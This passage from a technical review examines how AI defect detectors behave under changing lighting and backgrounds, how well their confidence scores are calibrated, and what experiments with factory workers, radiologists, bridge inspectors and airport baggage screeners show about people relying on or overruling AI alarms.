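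*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results for two versions of another detector under each lighting condition. Overexposure barely lowered AUROC, while underexposure lowered it by 2.6 points in one version and 4.0 in the other. A further lighting change lowered it by 6.7 and 2.5 points. Each comparison used 15 defective and at most 12 sound images per product, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Under one light, AUROC for vials rose by 6.7 and 12.0 points while the score for locating the defects fell by 8.9 and 13.2. Someone who checks only one kind of score could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a new lamp.

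Baitieva and colleagues compared how artificial and real changes in images affect detectors. When they used software to add noise, blur, shadows and tilted perspectives, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another detector's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. These changes were probably harsher than most plants would see. On photographs of aircraft engine blades taken with a different background, light or camera angle, PatchCore fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%, but a third detector, GLASS, fell from 72.7% to 55.6%. PatchCore's small drop is less reassuring because it performed poorly even before the conditions changed.

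A change of background alone can also lower a detector's scores. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in an older set of product images with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and the ranking of the detectors sometimes changed. A plant that chose the top-ranked detector from a test on plain backgrounds might therefore not get the best one for textured backgrounds.

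### New products and unfamiliar defects

Manufacturers with many products would like one model that can inspect them all. *Real-IAD Variety* (2025) tests this with 198,950 images of 160 kinds of object from 28 industries. Detectors that handle several products at once lost 10% to 20% of their performance when the number of products grew from 30 to 160. This result measures the effect of widening the product range, not of introducing a product the model has never seen.

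Training uses only sound items, so every defect in MVTec AD 2 is new to the model, but some are much harder to detect than others. For wall plugs, the method of Roming and colleagues had an F1 of 79.2% on the public test images but 26.4% on the hidden images taken under the training lighting. They attribute the difference to the hidden images having subtler defects, and probably also fewer of them, so that each false mark counts for more. This drop of 53 points is more than six times the drop caused by changing the lighting for the same product.

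The method also often fails on very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing pieces, such as an empty vial or a wall plug with a part broken off. Missing pieces are difficult for a model that searches for unusual patches, because everything that remains in the image may look normal. To detect the gap, the model would have to have learned what belongs there.

### Models that answer questions about images

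Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, could in principle use general knowledge to judge products they have never seen. A common test is MMAD, a set of multiple-choice questions about industrial images. Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space*, trained a model on about a fifth of the images and tested it on the rest. It averaged 87.1%, slightly above human experts' 86.7%. But the average includes questions such as what the object is, which the model answered correctly 98% of the time. The model scored 75.4% on whether the item had any defect, against 95.0% for experts and 86.9% for ordinary people.

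That test used products the model had been trained on. In a second test, Yeh and colleagues trained it on one collection of products and tested it on six others. Its balanced accuracy averaged 82.2%, ranging from 66.8% on a set of metal parts to 95.4% on a set of surface textures. The general-purpose models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 65.3% and 72.7%, but both have since been superseded.

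Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the number of misses either. With ten defective parts per thousand, a balanced accuracy of 82.2% could mean about two misses and 176 false alarms if the model does equally well on defective and sound parts, or 3.5 misses and 10 false alarms if it rarely raises an alarm.

Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMAD*, asked the same questions about 410 images before and after degrading them. They blurred half of the images and darkened the other half. These are the shares of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about defects in a single image:

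| Model | Original images | Blurred or dark images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74.2% | 69.5% |

Accuracy depended more on the type of product than on the quality of the image. On the original images, Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of these questions correctly for ordinary objects but 76.3% for cables, transistors and circuit boards. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 80.3% and 61.3%.

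The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In one example, a model correctly described frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had defects. When asked to confirm that the cable had no major defects, it answered that there were none. A worker who expects good parts could easily ask the second question, so a plant should set the wording in advance.

In April, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026) concluded in *MMR-AD* that general-purpose multimodal models were still "far behind the industrial requirements". Arunan and colleagues mostly tested small models that a plant could run on its own computers, and the other two are the lower-priced versions in their model families. The scores are therefore a guide to cheap on-site inspection, not to the best that AI can do.

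### Confidence after a change

In deferral, the AI's probability for each part determines whether the AI or a person handles it, so the probabilities must be accurate as well as rank the parts correctly. AUROC measures only the ranking. If a new lamp adds the same amount to every part's score, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold that used to flag 5% of sound parts may now flag most of them. F1 does depend on a threshold, but it doesn't show whether parts scored at 3% are defective 3% of the time.

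The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is Platt scaling, which *Beyond CLIP* (2026) applies to several defect detectors. It takes a separate set of labelled images and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that a score *s* gives

probability of a defect = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The fit holds only while a given score corresponds to the same chance of a defect. For example, if a dimmer lamp lowered *as* by 1.8 for every part, the fit would give 0.5% for a part with a 3% chance of a defect, which is the costly error from the earlier lighting example.

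A model's stated probabilities also depend on the share of defective parts in the data used to fit them. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) reports results on engine-blade photographs of which 1,149 show defects and 490 do not, a defect rate of 70%. If a plant fitted probabilities on such a mix and then used them on a line with 1% defects, a stated 50% chance of a defect would mean an actual chance of about 0.4%, even if the images were otherwise alike. Engineers can correct for this if they know the line's true defect rate, but they often don't know it where conditions vary.

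Few studies appear to have directly measured calibration in defect detection after conditions change, and even fewer appear to have tested deferral in that situation. The closest evidence comes from Pfab and Rothering's solder-joint gate, which met its limit on missed defects in ordinary testing but not on later boards. An implementer should therefore rely on a supplier's calibration figures only if they come from images taken after a change like the ones the plant expects.

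### When a plant can control the light or retrain

At a fixed indoor station, factories can largely avoid problems from changing conditions by enclosing the camera, replacing lamps on schedule and retraining the model when the product changes. In their report on the competition, Heckler-Kram and colleagues agree that manufacturing conditions are usually stable, but add that ageing lamps and stray light can still cause false rejections.

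Adapting a model can also require few images. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) corrects an existing detector using at most eight images of parts from the new batch that someone has verified as sound. At each position in the image, the method finds how these parts differ from one another, treats those differences as harmless and removes them from later images before the detector scores those images. On MVTec AD 2, this raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. On the engine blades, it raised PatchCore's AUROC only from 64.1% to 66.3%, but raised a newer detector's from 73.6% to 88.1%. The effects were small and mixed on two test sets without a deliberate change, so there is little reason to apply the correction when conditions have not changed.

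The method requires someone to know that conditions have changed and to check the eight parts carefully for defects. If one of them has a faint scratch that the check misses, the correction will treat the scratch as harmless variation at that spot. Such mistakes seem to do fairly little harm in ordinary retraining. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 16% of the defect-free training images with images of defective parts, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7%.

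The approach has much less information to draw on outdoors. Eight photographs of a bridge at noon don't show where the shadows will fall at four o'clock or what the concrete looks like when wet. Correcting for each position in the image also requires the same part of the object to appear in the same place every time, which isn't guaranteed with a camera on a drone. Training on images from many kinds of weather would help, but someone has to collect them, and they may still not include the next combination of rain, dirt and low sun.

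Retraining on defects has a different limit, because a plant has no examples of defects that have not yet occurred. Even plentiful examples of known defects may help less than expected. Baitieva and colleagues trained two detectors with 1,000 images of defective parts from the production line described above. With 2% of defective parts missed, the better detector could clear 21.3% of sound parts, a smaller share than MMR cleared after training on sound parts alone. The two detectors were older designs, and a newer one might use the examples better.

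A plant that cannot prevent changes in conditions can try to detect them. Baitieva and colleagues point out that most of these detectors could serve as drift alarms, because they react to small departures from the training images. If scores rise on nearly every part at once, the likely cause is the lamp or the camera, and the plant can suspend automatic decisions until someone has checked both. The alarm would probably miss a change that hides defects without making sound parts look unusual, such as a slight lens blur that removes thin scratches from the image.

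## Experiments with factory and bridge inspectors

A person who reviews an AI's decisions may correct its errors or add new ones, and experiments with inspectors can measure both. In the summer of 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked employees at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect images of circuit boards with an AI's advice (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, while those who also saw where it had flagged a possible defect did very slightly better.

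### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each worker judged the same 200 images, of which 172 showed sound boards and 28 showed boards with missing, wrong or faulty components. The screen imitated the plant's inspection software. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. The AI gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI made mistakes, but nobody told them how often.

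The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score plus a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that differ from a sound board. Senoner and colleagues also gave everyone a photograph of a faultless board for comparison, as Siemens normally does. Of the 56 participants, six ran out of time and two approved every board, so the results cover 48 workers and 9,600 judgements. The error counts in this table follow from the published rates:

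| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Defects caught | Misses per 200 boards | False alarms per 200 boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | 88.6% | 82.0% | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy seven points below the AI's. Letting the AI decide would have cut both missed defects and false alarms by more than half. Adding the heatmap raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them, as both groups took about five seconds per image. But workers with the heatmap were only 0.7 points ahead of the AI. They missed as many defects as it did and raised about two fewer false alarms per 200 boards, which took them roughly a quarter of an hour to inspect.

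The AI was wrong on five of the 200 images. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the wrong predictions, so a typical worker fixed about four of the five. But they also overruled 6.5% of the 195 right predictions, which added about 13 errors. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions and 1.4% of the right ones, so they fixed nearly all five errors and added about three.

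The workers without heatmaps therefore trusted the AI too little, the reverse of automation bias. This differs from the mistake in the model by Amin and colleagues, where people know how precise the AI is but count shared evidence twice. The Siemens workers did not know how good the AI was, and they mostly erred by rejecting good advice. Telling them its accuracy might have helped, but the experiment did not test that.

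Most of the remaining misses were defects that the AI had flagged and a worker had cleared. Workers who saw only the AI's score left fewer than one AI error uncorrected on average but missed five defects, so the AI must have flagged at least four of those five. Among workers who also saw heatmaps, nearly all the missed defects had been flagged. A plant could prevent such misses by letting the AI's rejections stand and having people review only the items it passes.

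At the prices from the earlier worked example (200 for a miss, 5 for a false reject and 1 for a review), the 200 boards would cost roughly 415 with the AI alone, 595 if workers with heatmaps reviewed every board, and 220 if the same workers reviewed only the boards the AI passed. The last figure assumes that the workers would judge those boards as they did in the experiment, and it is based on just two AI misses.

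There are other reasons for caution. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how well these workers inspect unaided. The researchers used a preregistered rule to exclude the two workers who approved everything, and the benefit of heatmaps held up with them included. In a plant, though, the defects that such a worker misses would still get through. At least one of the researchers now works at EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers.

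When Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with online recruits with no experience of the work, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the Siemens staff. Comparing a marked spot with a photograph of a good board evidently takes little expertise.

### The same test with chest X-rays

In early 2024 the team ran a parallel experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, and again saw either a score alone or a score with a heatmap. The AI was weaker than the one at Siemens, though by coincidence it also made five errors.

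| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Images with lesions caught | Misses per 50 images | False alarms per 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | 2 | 3 |
| Radiologists with the score | 79.1% | 90.4% | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Radiologists with the score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 0.7 | 9.8 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, but they did not help the radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, against 57.7% for those with only the score, and 17.9% of its right predictions, against 27.6%. Heatmaps made the radiologists agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right.

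The reference photograph is one likely reason for the difference from Siemens. A factory worker can compare a coloured patch with the same spot on a good board and see that nothing is wrong, whereas a radiologist has no picture of the same chest in perfect health. Bridge inspectors also lack a reference photograph unless the owner keeps photographs from earlier inspections.

However, the finding about wrong predictions is fragile, because the many radiologists all judged the same five AI errors, and a different five could have reversed the result. The much more favourable figure from Siemens has the same weakness.

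The table also shows that the case for human review depends heavily on the relative costs of misses and false alarms. The radiologists made at least twice as many errors as the AI, but far fewer misses. If a miss cost 40 times as much as a false alarm, as in the factory example, their errors would cost less than half as much as the AI's. Part of this difference arises because the radiologists were more cautious, and a fair comparison would have tested the AI at several cut-offs.

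### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A separate method usually produces the heatmap after the AI has classified the item, so the AI can correctly call an item defective while the heatmap highlights a sound part of it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested how such a highlight affects the person who sees it. The researchers ran two experiments at Dresden University of Technology, each with 30 people from the university's volunteer pool, aged 25 on average.

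The participants looked for a single small fault in photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. They had five seconds per mould. In the trials with AI, a message before each mould said whether the AI had found a fault. In half of these trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control when and how it went wrong.

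The first experiment mixed six kinds of fault, and error rates ranged from 4% for air bubbles and nuts to 45% for fractures. The second used only fractures, on an evenly lit mould, with 150 moulds in each half. Its results were:

| AI's verdict | Position of the red box | Share of moulds | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly "faulty" | On the fault | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
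| Rightly "faulty" | On a sound bar | 10.0% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Wrongly "okay" | No box | 10.0% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Rightly "okay" | No box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Wrongly "faulty" | On a sound bar | 10.0% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The first experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A well-placed box cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and a misplaced one raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

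The researchers also recorded where people looked. In the second experiment, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. Their gaze landed on the real fault in 54% of moulds with a misplaced box and 75% of those without a box. They seem to have checked the box, found good chocolate and concluded that the AI was wrong. The AI's verdict was correct, so accepting it without checking would have given the right answer every time. Participants varied a lot, though, and most searched the rest of the mould for a while.

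The same shortcut did no harm when the AI raised a false alarm, because the mould really was sound. But chocolate is easy to judge, since any irregularity is a fault. Müller and colleagues point out that false alarms did more harm in earlier studies of baggage and military images, where people had to decide whether the marked object was dangerous. Inspecting concrete with stains and old repairs is probably more like inspecting baggage, because the inspector has to decide whether a marked irregularity is a defect.

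Overall, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second experiment and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. On faulty moulds that the AI flagged, good boxes removed 30.8 errors per hundred and misplaced ones added 24.8. At those rates, boxes would reduce errors on such moulds as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. This calculation assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but if boxes were nearly always right, people would probably rely on them more, and each misplaced box could do more harm.

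In the second chocolate experiment, the AI's verdicts were right for 80% of moulds, counting those with misplaced boxes. People who saw only the verdict were right 75.7% of the time and missed about 34% of faults, while the AI missed 15%. With boxes, people missed about 17%. As in the Siemens experiment, highlighting reduced people's misses to roughly the AI's level, and their advantage over the AI was that they raised fewer false alarms.

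A change in conditions can affect verdicts and highlights differently, as one change of light did for vials in the tests of INP-Former. After each change, a plant should therefore check that the highlights are in the right place as well as that the verdicts are right. Müller and colleagues suggest that users may need to learn that a right verdict can come with a wrong explanation, though they did not test such training.

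Other research on heatmaps is also mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps can improve performance but often have no effect or even make it worse. Benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image, as inspection does, than in tasks that focused on the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, likewise found both good and bad effects from explaining the AI's output or showing its uncertainty. Senoner and colleagues cite a hospital experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points of accuracy. They think the gain may have been small because participants had also seen a deliberately biased AI and so trusted the AI less. If that is right, heatmaps could become less useful once a plant's inspectors have seen the AI fail after a lighting change.

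### Descriptions that mislead

An AI that generates text can explain its judgments in words instead of with a heatmap. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, tested this on visual defects in video games, such as missing textures, objects that pass through walls and wrong shadows. An older model, GPT-4o, described each screenshot and judged what was wrong with it.

The 276 participants, nearly all of them gamers, each judged 40 of the 800 test cases and earned more money for better scores. They had to identify up to two defects per screenshot, and about 10% of the cases had none. Without help, they scored 41.3% of the available points. This rose to 62.7% with the AI's help, and to 64.4% when they also had the game's design documents and explanations of possible defects. Without the AI, this background information made no significant difference.

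The AI helped most when the image was hard to see. In screenshots with low visibility, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 71.6%. For subtle defects, it rose from 36.6% to 54.7%, and to 62.3% when background information was also provided. AI assistance can therefore still be useful in poor viewing conditions, provided that the AI performs well in them.

The picture changes when the AI was wrong:

| AI's output | Without AI | With AI | With AI and background information |
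|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, right description | 37.0% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Wrong verdict, wrong description | 30.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| No defect reported where there was one | 34.8% | 24.6% | 35.7% |

A correct description apparently gave people enough information to reject a wrong verdict. When the description was wrong too, only a tenth of the points remained. As in the chocolate experiment, people relied heavily on the evidence the AI offered for its verdict, but they made the opposite error. In the chocolate experiment, bad evidence led people to reject a correct verdict, because they could see at a glance that the box was empty. A fluent description of a whole scene is harder to check, and here it seems to have led people to accept a wrong verdict.

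Background information offset the harm when the AI missed a defect, perhaps because people knew what the scene should contain. It did not help when the AI reported defects in images that had none. These false alarms often occurred on highly stylised scenes, where the AI mistook deliberate artistic choices for errors. Factories have a similar problem when a designer introduces a new finish and the inspection software still checks for the old one.

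These figures are less reliable than those from Siemens. Participants all seem to have gone through the four conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They also spent only about nine seconds on each case. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI was 97.1% accurate under controlled conditions. If that applies to all 800 cases, the AI gave wrong verdicts in only about 23, and only a few of those had a correct description. Participants could then also have scored much higher by copying the AI, although their scores and the AI's accuracy may not be comparable.

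### Bridge inspection by drone

Without AI, bridge inspectors detect defects less accurately than factory workers. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a paper on aircraft engine blades, cites earlier measurements of detection accuracy, which was 52% for highway bridges, 67% for piston rings and 75% for precision parts of nuclear weapons. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, a study from Purdue University, compared hands-on inspections of steel specimens with 23 drone-assisted inspections of the same specimens. Results varied considerably between inspections with both methods, so a drone alone does not solve the problem.

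Adding AI to the drone changes what the inspector has to pay attention to. In a University of Iowa study, *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) recorded participants' physiological signals and behaviour during a simulated drone inspection, carried out either without AI or with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants' performance was linked to their vigilance, gaze patterns, intensity of mental processing and efficiency of visual scanning. The researchers also identified ways of scanning the scene that went with a higher chance of missing critical damage, separately for work with and without AI.

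A bridge owner should therefore not assume that an inspector's existing habits will suit AI-assisted work. Training would have to cover how to divide attention between the AI's marks and the rest of the structure. The study mainly identifies signs of inattention, though, and an owner can't tell from those signs alone whether an 80%-accurate AI raises or lowers the number of missed cracks.

*Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (Dalilian, 2024) takes the idea further with a monitor meant to detect when an inspector is likely to miss damage. The monitor uses a neural network to analyze brain-wave readings, eye movements and drone control inputs. In principle, it could trigger a second look at the stretches where the first inspector's attention lapsed. But inspectors would have to wear the sensors at work, and a method developed in a simulator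 would still have to work on a windy riverbank.

*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes a simpler arrangement, in which the AI marks possible cracks on a bridge deck and an inspector judges each one. The model rarely missed continuous cracks in the test images, and most of its false alarms were short segments. In the framework, these serve as prompts to look more closely, and inspectors are expected to make fewer slips because they no longer have to search everything. The chocolate experiments are a reason to test this with people first. An inspector who checks mainly the marks may search the unmarked concrete less, and any crack the AI missed would be there.

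### A robot that hands over metal cases

In all of these experiments, a person judged every item. In *An investigation of defect inspection performance through human-robot collaboration*, Sanjaya, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) instead built a system that refers an item to a person only when the AI is not confident enough. A robot arm with a camera inspects metal cases for solid-state drives, a kind of computer storage, and a screen prompts a person when a case needs human inspection. The person puts the case back on the tray if it is good or takes it away if it is defective, and sensors under the tray register the decision.

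The robot alone handled more than 1,600 cases an hour when confidence was high, and the rate stayed above 900 when confidence was low and the person joined in. The review adds little time, since a case takes about four seconds with the person and a little over two without. The person also handles the case itself, whereas the workers at Siemens had only images.

Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that a person and a robot together outperformed either alone. However, their headline figures measure speed, not how many defects were missed. They also represented harder conditions, such as a change of lighting, by using different confidence thresholds. This shows what happens when the system's confidence is low, but its confidence may stay high after a real change of lighting.

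### Short sessions and frequent defects

Defects were far more common in these experiments than on most production lines. They appeared in 14% of the images in both tests by Senoner and colleagues, in two thirds of the chocolate moulds and in about 90% of the game cases. When defects are rarer, a smaller share of the AI's alarms are correct. At Siemens, 26 of the AI's 29 alarms were correct, but if 1% of boards were defective and its error rates stayed the same, only about 35% would be. That could cause the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore alarms because so many are false. Researchers have studied this effect more closely in baggage screeners.

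The AI's misses would also become much harder to find. In the experiment, about one in 85 of the boards that the AI passed was defective. If only 1% of all boards were defective, that would fall to about one in 1,360. A worker who spent five seconds on each passed board would look at good boards for nearly two hours, on average, before reaching a defective one. Workers would probably not still correct 97% of the AI's errors under those conditions.

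A lower defect rate also reverses the earlier cost comparison. At the same prices, the AI alone would cost about 230 per thousand boards, while the time to review its passes would cost more than 970, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Having people review every pass would then make sense only if misses cost far more, as they may on a bridge. Otherwise, reviewing only the boards with doubtful scores would be better, provided the scores are well calibrated.

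The sessions were also short. At their usual pace, the Siemens workers took about 17 minutes and the radiologists about nine, while the average game tester took six. An inspector's shift lasts hours, and in the mammogram workshop that Mou and colleagues cite, false alarms rose markedly within a single morning. Over weeks, workers may also change how they use an AI as they learn which alarms they can ignore.

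The defects were mostly familiar too. Participants in the first chocolate experiment saw enlarged pictures of all six fault types beforehand, and the Siemens staff knew the boards well. Senoner and colleagues argue that the ability to overrule the AI is valuable because dust or a change in lighting can always cause errors. But conditions did not change during their experiment, so the workers never had to notice that an AI they had come to trust was getting worse.

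A plant could test this with its own staff. The Siemens experiment took about half an hour for each worker on one shift. A test for a line where conditions vary would use images taken before and after a change of lamp or supplier. It would include dozens of AI errors instead of five, and a group working without AI. It would also let people handle some of the parts, since none of these experiments measured how many more errors inspectors catch when they pick up a part instead of looking at a picture of it.

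## Experiments with baggage screeners

Airports have two ways of handling alarms from an automatic explosives detector. In on-screen alarm resolution, the detector acts as an adviser. It draws a red frame around a suspicious area of the X-ray image, and the officer at the screen (the screener) either clears the bag or sends it to a search table. In automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to the search table, whatever the screener thinks. This is the triage that relies on the AI's "reject", because screeners still judge the bags without an alarm. Researchers have tested both procedures with professional screeners. The results bear on whether a person should be able to overrule the machine, which the Siemens and chocolate experiments did not test because a person always made the final decision.

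CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre that also supplies training software for screeners, reports that airports in most countries use automated decision. Some countries keep on-screen resolution because detectors raise so many false alarms that searching every flagged bag would slow the checkpoint.

### Comparing the two procedures

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared on-screen resolution, automated decision and screening without a detector in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms. The researchers judged the increase acceptable in daily operation and advised airports to consider automated decision.

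The benefit of a detector depended on the screener's experience. Screeners with less than a year in the job became much better at finding both complete bombs and explosives that are harder to recognise. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, so the detector improved only their detection of the harder targets.

Part of the advantage of automated decision follows from its rules, which don't let anyone dismiss a true alarm. The experiments show that, when screeners can dismiss alarms, they dismiss enough true ones for this to matter.

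### Why screeners ignore true alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, looked for the cause. They had 122 screeners resolve alarms on screen with one of three simulated detectors. CASRA gives these figures:

| Simulated detector | Explosives flagged | Other bags flagged | Positive predictive value | Alarms that screeners acted on |
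|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Sensitive, but switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

With the sensitive detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, a strong cry-wolf effect. The last two columns of the table are almost the same, which suggests that screeners agree with alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Psychologists call this probability matching. The conference abstract *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* proposes this explanation, particularly for difficult targets.

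Probability matching is a poor strategy, though it may feel reasonable. If 30% of alarms are right and a screener who can't tell which acts on a random 30% of them, the screener will find only 30% of the flagged bombs. It is better to compare the harm from a missed bomb with the burden of a search, as in the factory example. On average, clearing a flagged bag does 0.3 times the harm of a missed bomb, so a search is worthwhile if a missed bomb is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a search. It plainly is, so screeners should search every flagged bag.

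The screeners did, however, act on true alarms more often than on false ones, and they cleared most of the sensitive detector's false alarms. As a result, they rejected about as many harmless bags with that detector as with the other two. They also found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, even with the detector that flagged only 21% of explosives. On-screen resolution can therefore work well when people can judge for themselves what is inside the red frame.

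Screeners who dismissed the sensitive detector's alarms wasted much of its ability to find difficult targets. If they ignored half of its true alarms, they and the detector together could have found at most about 57% of these targets, and only if the screeners found everything the detector missed. The detector with few false alarms would flag 60% by itself. An airport could therefore catch more of the difficult targets with a less sensitive detector whose alarms screeners must act on than with a more sensitive one whose alarms they may dismiss.

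When the positive predictive value is below 0.5, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. CASRA's version of the advice is that screeners should send every flagged bag to be searched, or the airport should adopt automated decision-making. These options are almost the same in practice, except that screeners can fail to follow the instruction.

Nearly all detectors would fall below the limit of 0.5 at an airport, so the limit would not separate good detectors from bad ones there. The published rates imply that about 8% to 9% of the test images contained explosives. At real checkpoints the share is about 1% to 2%, and almost all of these are test images or covert tests. At a base rate of 1%, the positive predictive value would be about 4% for the sensitive detector and 11% for the one with few false alarms. A detector that flags 80% of explosives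 would have to flag fewer than about 0.8% of other bags to reach 0.5. The cry-wolf effect may also be stronger at such low values than it was in the experiment.

The number of searches limits automated decision. The sensitive detector would send about 200 of every 1,000 bags to the search table, which CASRA calls impractical. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the number would fall to about 50, and computer simulations suggest that airports could handle this without extra staff. Newer scanners based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, may reach that rate or a lower one. But the people at the search table would still find nothing in the great majority of bags. They could start to search carelessly for the same reason that screeners ignore alarms, and an experiment that doesn't include the bag search cannot detect this.

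### When the images get harder

When conditions vary, inspectors sometimes face images that are harder to judge than usual. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022; Huegli is also spelled Hügli) analyzes how 98 screeners performed on easier and harder images. One group saw the easier images and another saw the harder ones, both with a simulated detector that flagged 75% of explosives and 9% of other images. A third group saw the easier images without a detector.

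| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Explosives missed by the detector that screeners missed too | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless bags without an alarm that screeners rejected | 9% | 3% |

On harder images, screeners dismissed more true alarms and corrected fewer of the detector's misses. The researchers attribute the misses to over-reliance on the detector, an example of automation bias. This may be partly right, but no group judged the harder images without a detector, so the screeners might have missed the same explosives without one. The figures for missed explosives also come from only four images per screener.

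The researchers had told the screeners how often the detector was right and wrong, and the screeners had practised on 56 images with feedback. In the Siemens experiment, workers overruled good advice without knowing how accurate the AI was, which left open whether knowing would have helped. Information about accuracy might help somewhat, but it was far from enough for these screeners.

The rates in the table also allow an estimate of what would have happened under automated decision:

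| Procedure | Explosives caught, easier images | Harmless bags searched, easier images | Explosives caught, harder images | Harmless bags searched, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener resolves the alarm | 54% | 9% | 39% | 4% |
| Every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 18% | 80% | 13% |

On the harder images, searching every bag that set off an alarm would have doubled the share of explosives caught, but would also have meant searching about nine more harmless bags in every hundred. This assumes that searches find everything and that screeners would judge bags without an alarm as they did in the experiment. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend searching every flagged bag, while screeners keep looking for explosives in the others.

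The detector was equally accurate in both groups because the researchers placed the red frames by hand. A real change in conditions would often make the detector less accurate too. Under the same assumptions, binding alarms would still catch at least as many explosives as optional alarms from the same detector, but if it began flagging half of all bags, staff would struggle to search them all. The case for automated decision therefore depends on someone monitoring the alarm rate.

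### Alarms in the wrong place

A false alarm for explosives can appear on a bag that contains a different forbidden item, such as a knife. The alarm's frame then marks something harmless while the forbidden item is elsewhere in the image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call this a miscue in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They tested its effect on 112 screeners and analysed data from 99 of them.

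Each screener judged 534 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. The simulated detector correctly flagged 48 of the 64 images with explosives and wrongly flagged 32 others. The groups differed only in which images were wrongly flagged. In the first group all 32 showed harmless bags, in the second they all showed bags with a gun or knife, and in the third they were split evenly between the two types.

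The detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower in the second and third groups than in the first. Guns are easier to recognise, and miscues affected their detection less. Screeners in all groups found between 90% and 93% of explosives, compared with 75% for the detector alone, which again shows that people can improve detection a lot when they know what the target looks like.

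Knife detection probably fell by more on images with a misplaced frame than it did overall. In the second group, only half of the knife images had one, so if the harm was confined to these, detection on them fell by about 16 points. In the third group, only a quarter had one, yet overall detection fell by a similar amount to the second group's. Either a misplaced frame did more harm when screeners couldn't predict what a wrong alarm meant, or the mixture of errors also made them worse on images without a frame. The researchers favour the first kind of explanation, suggesting that screeners in the second group learned that a wrong alarm was a reason to look for something else.

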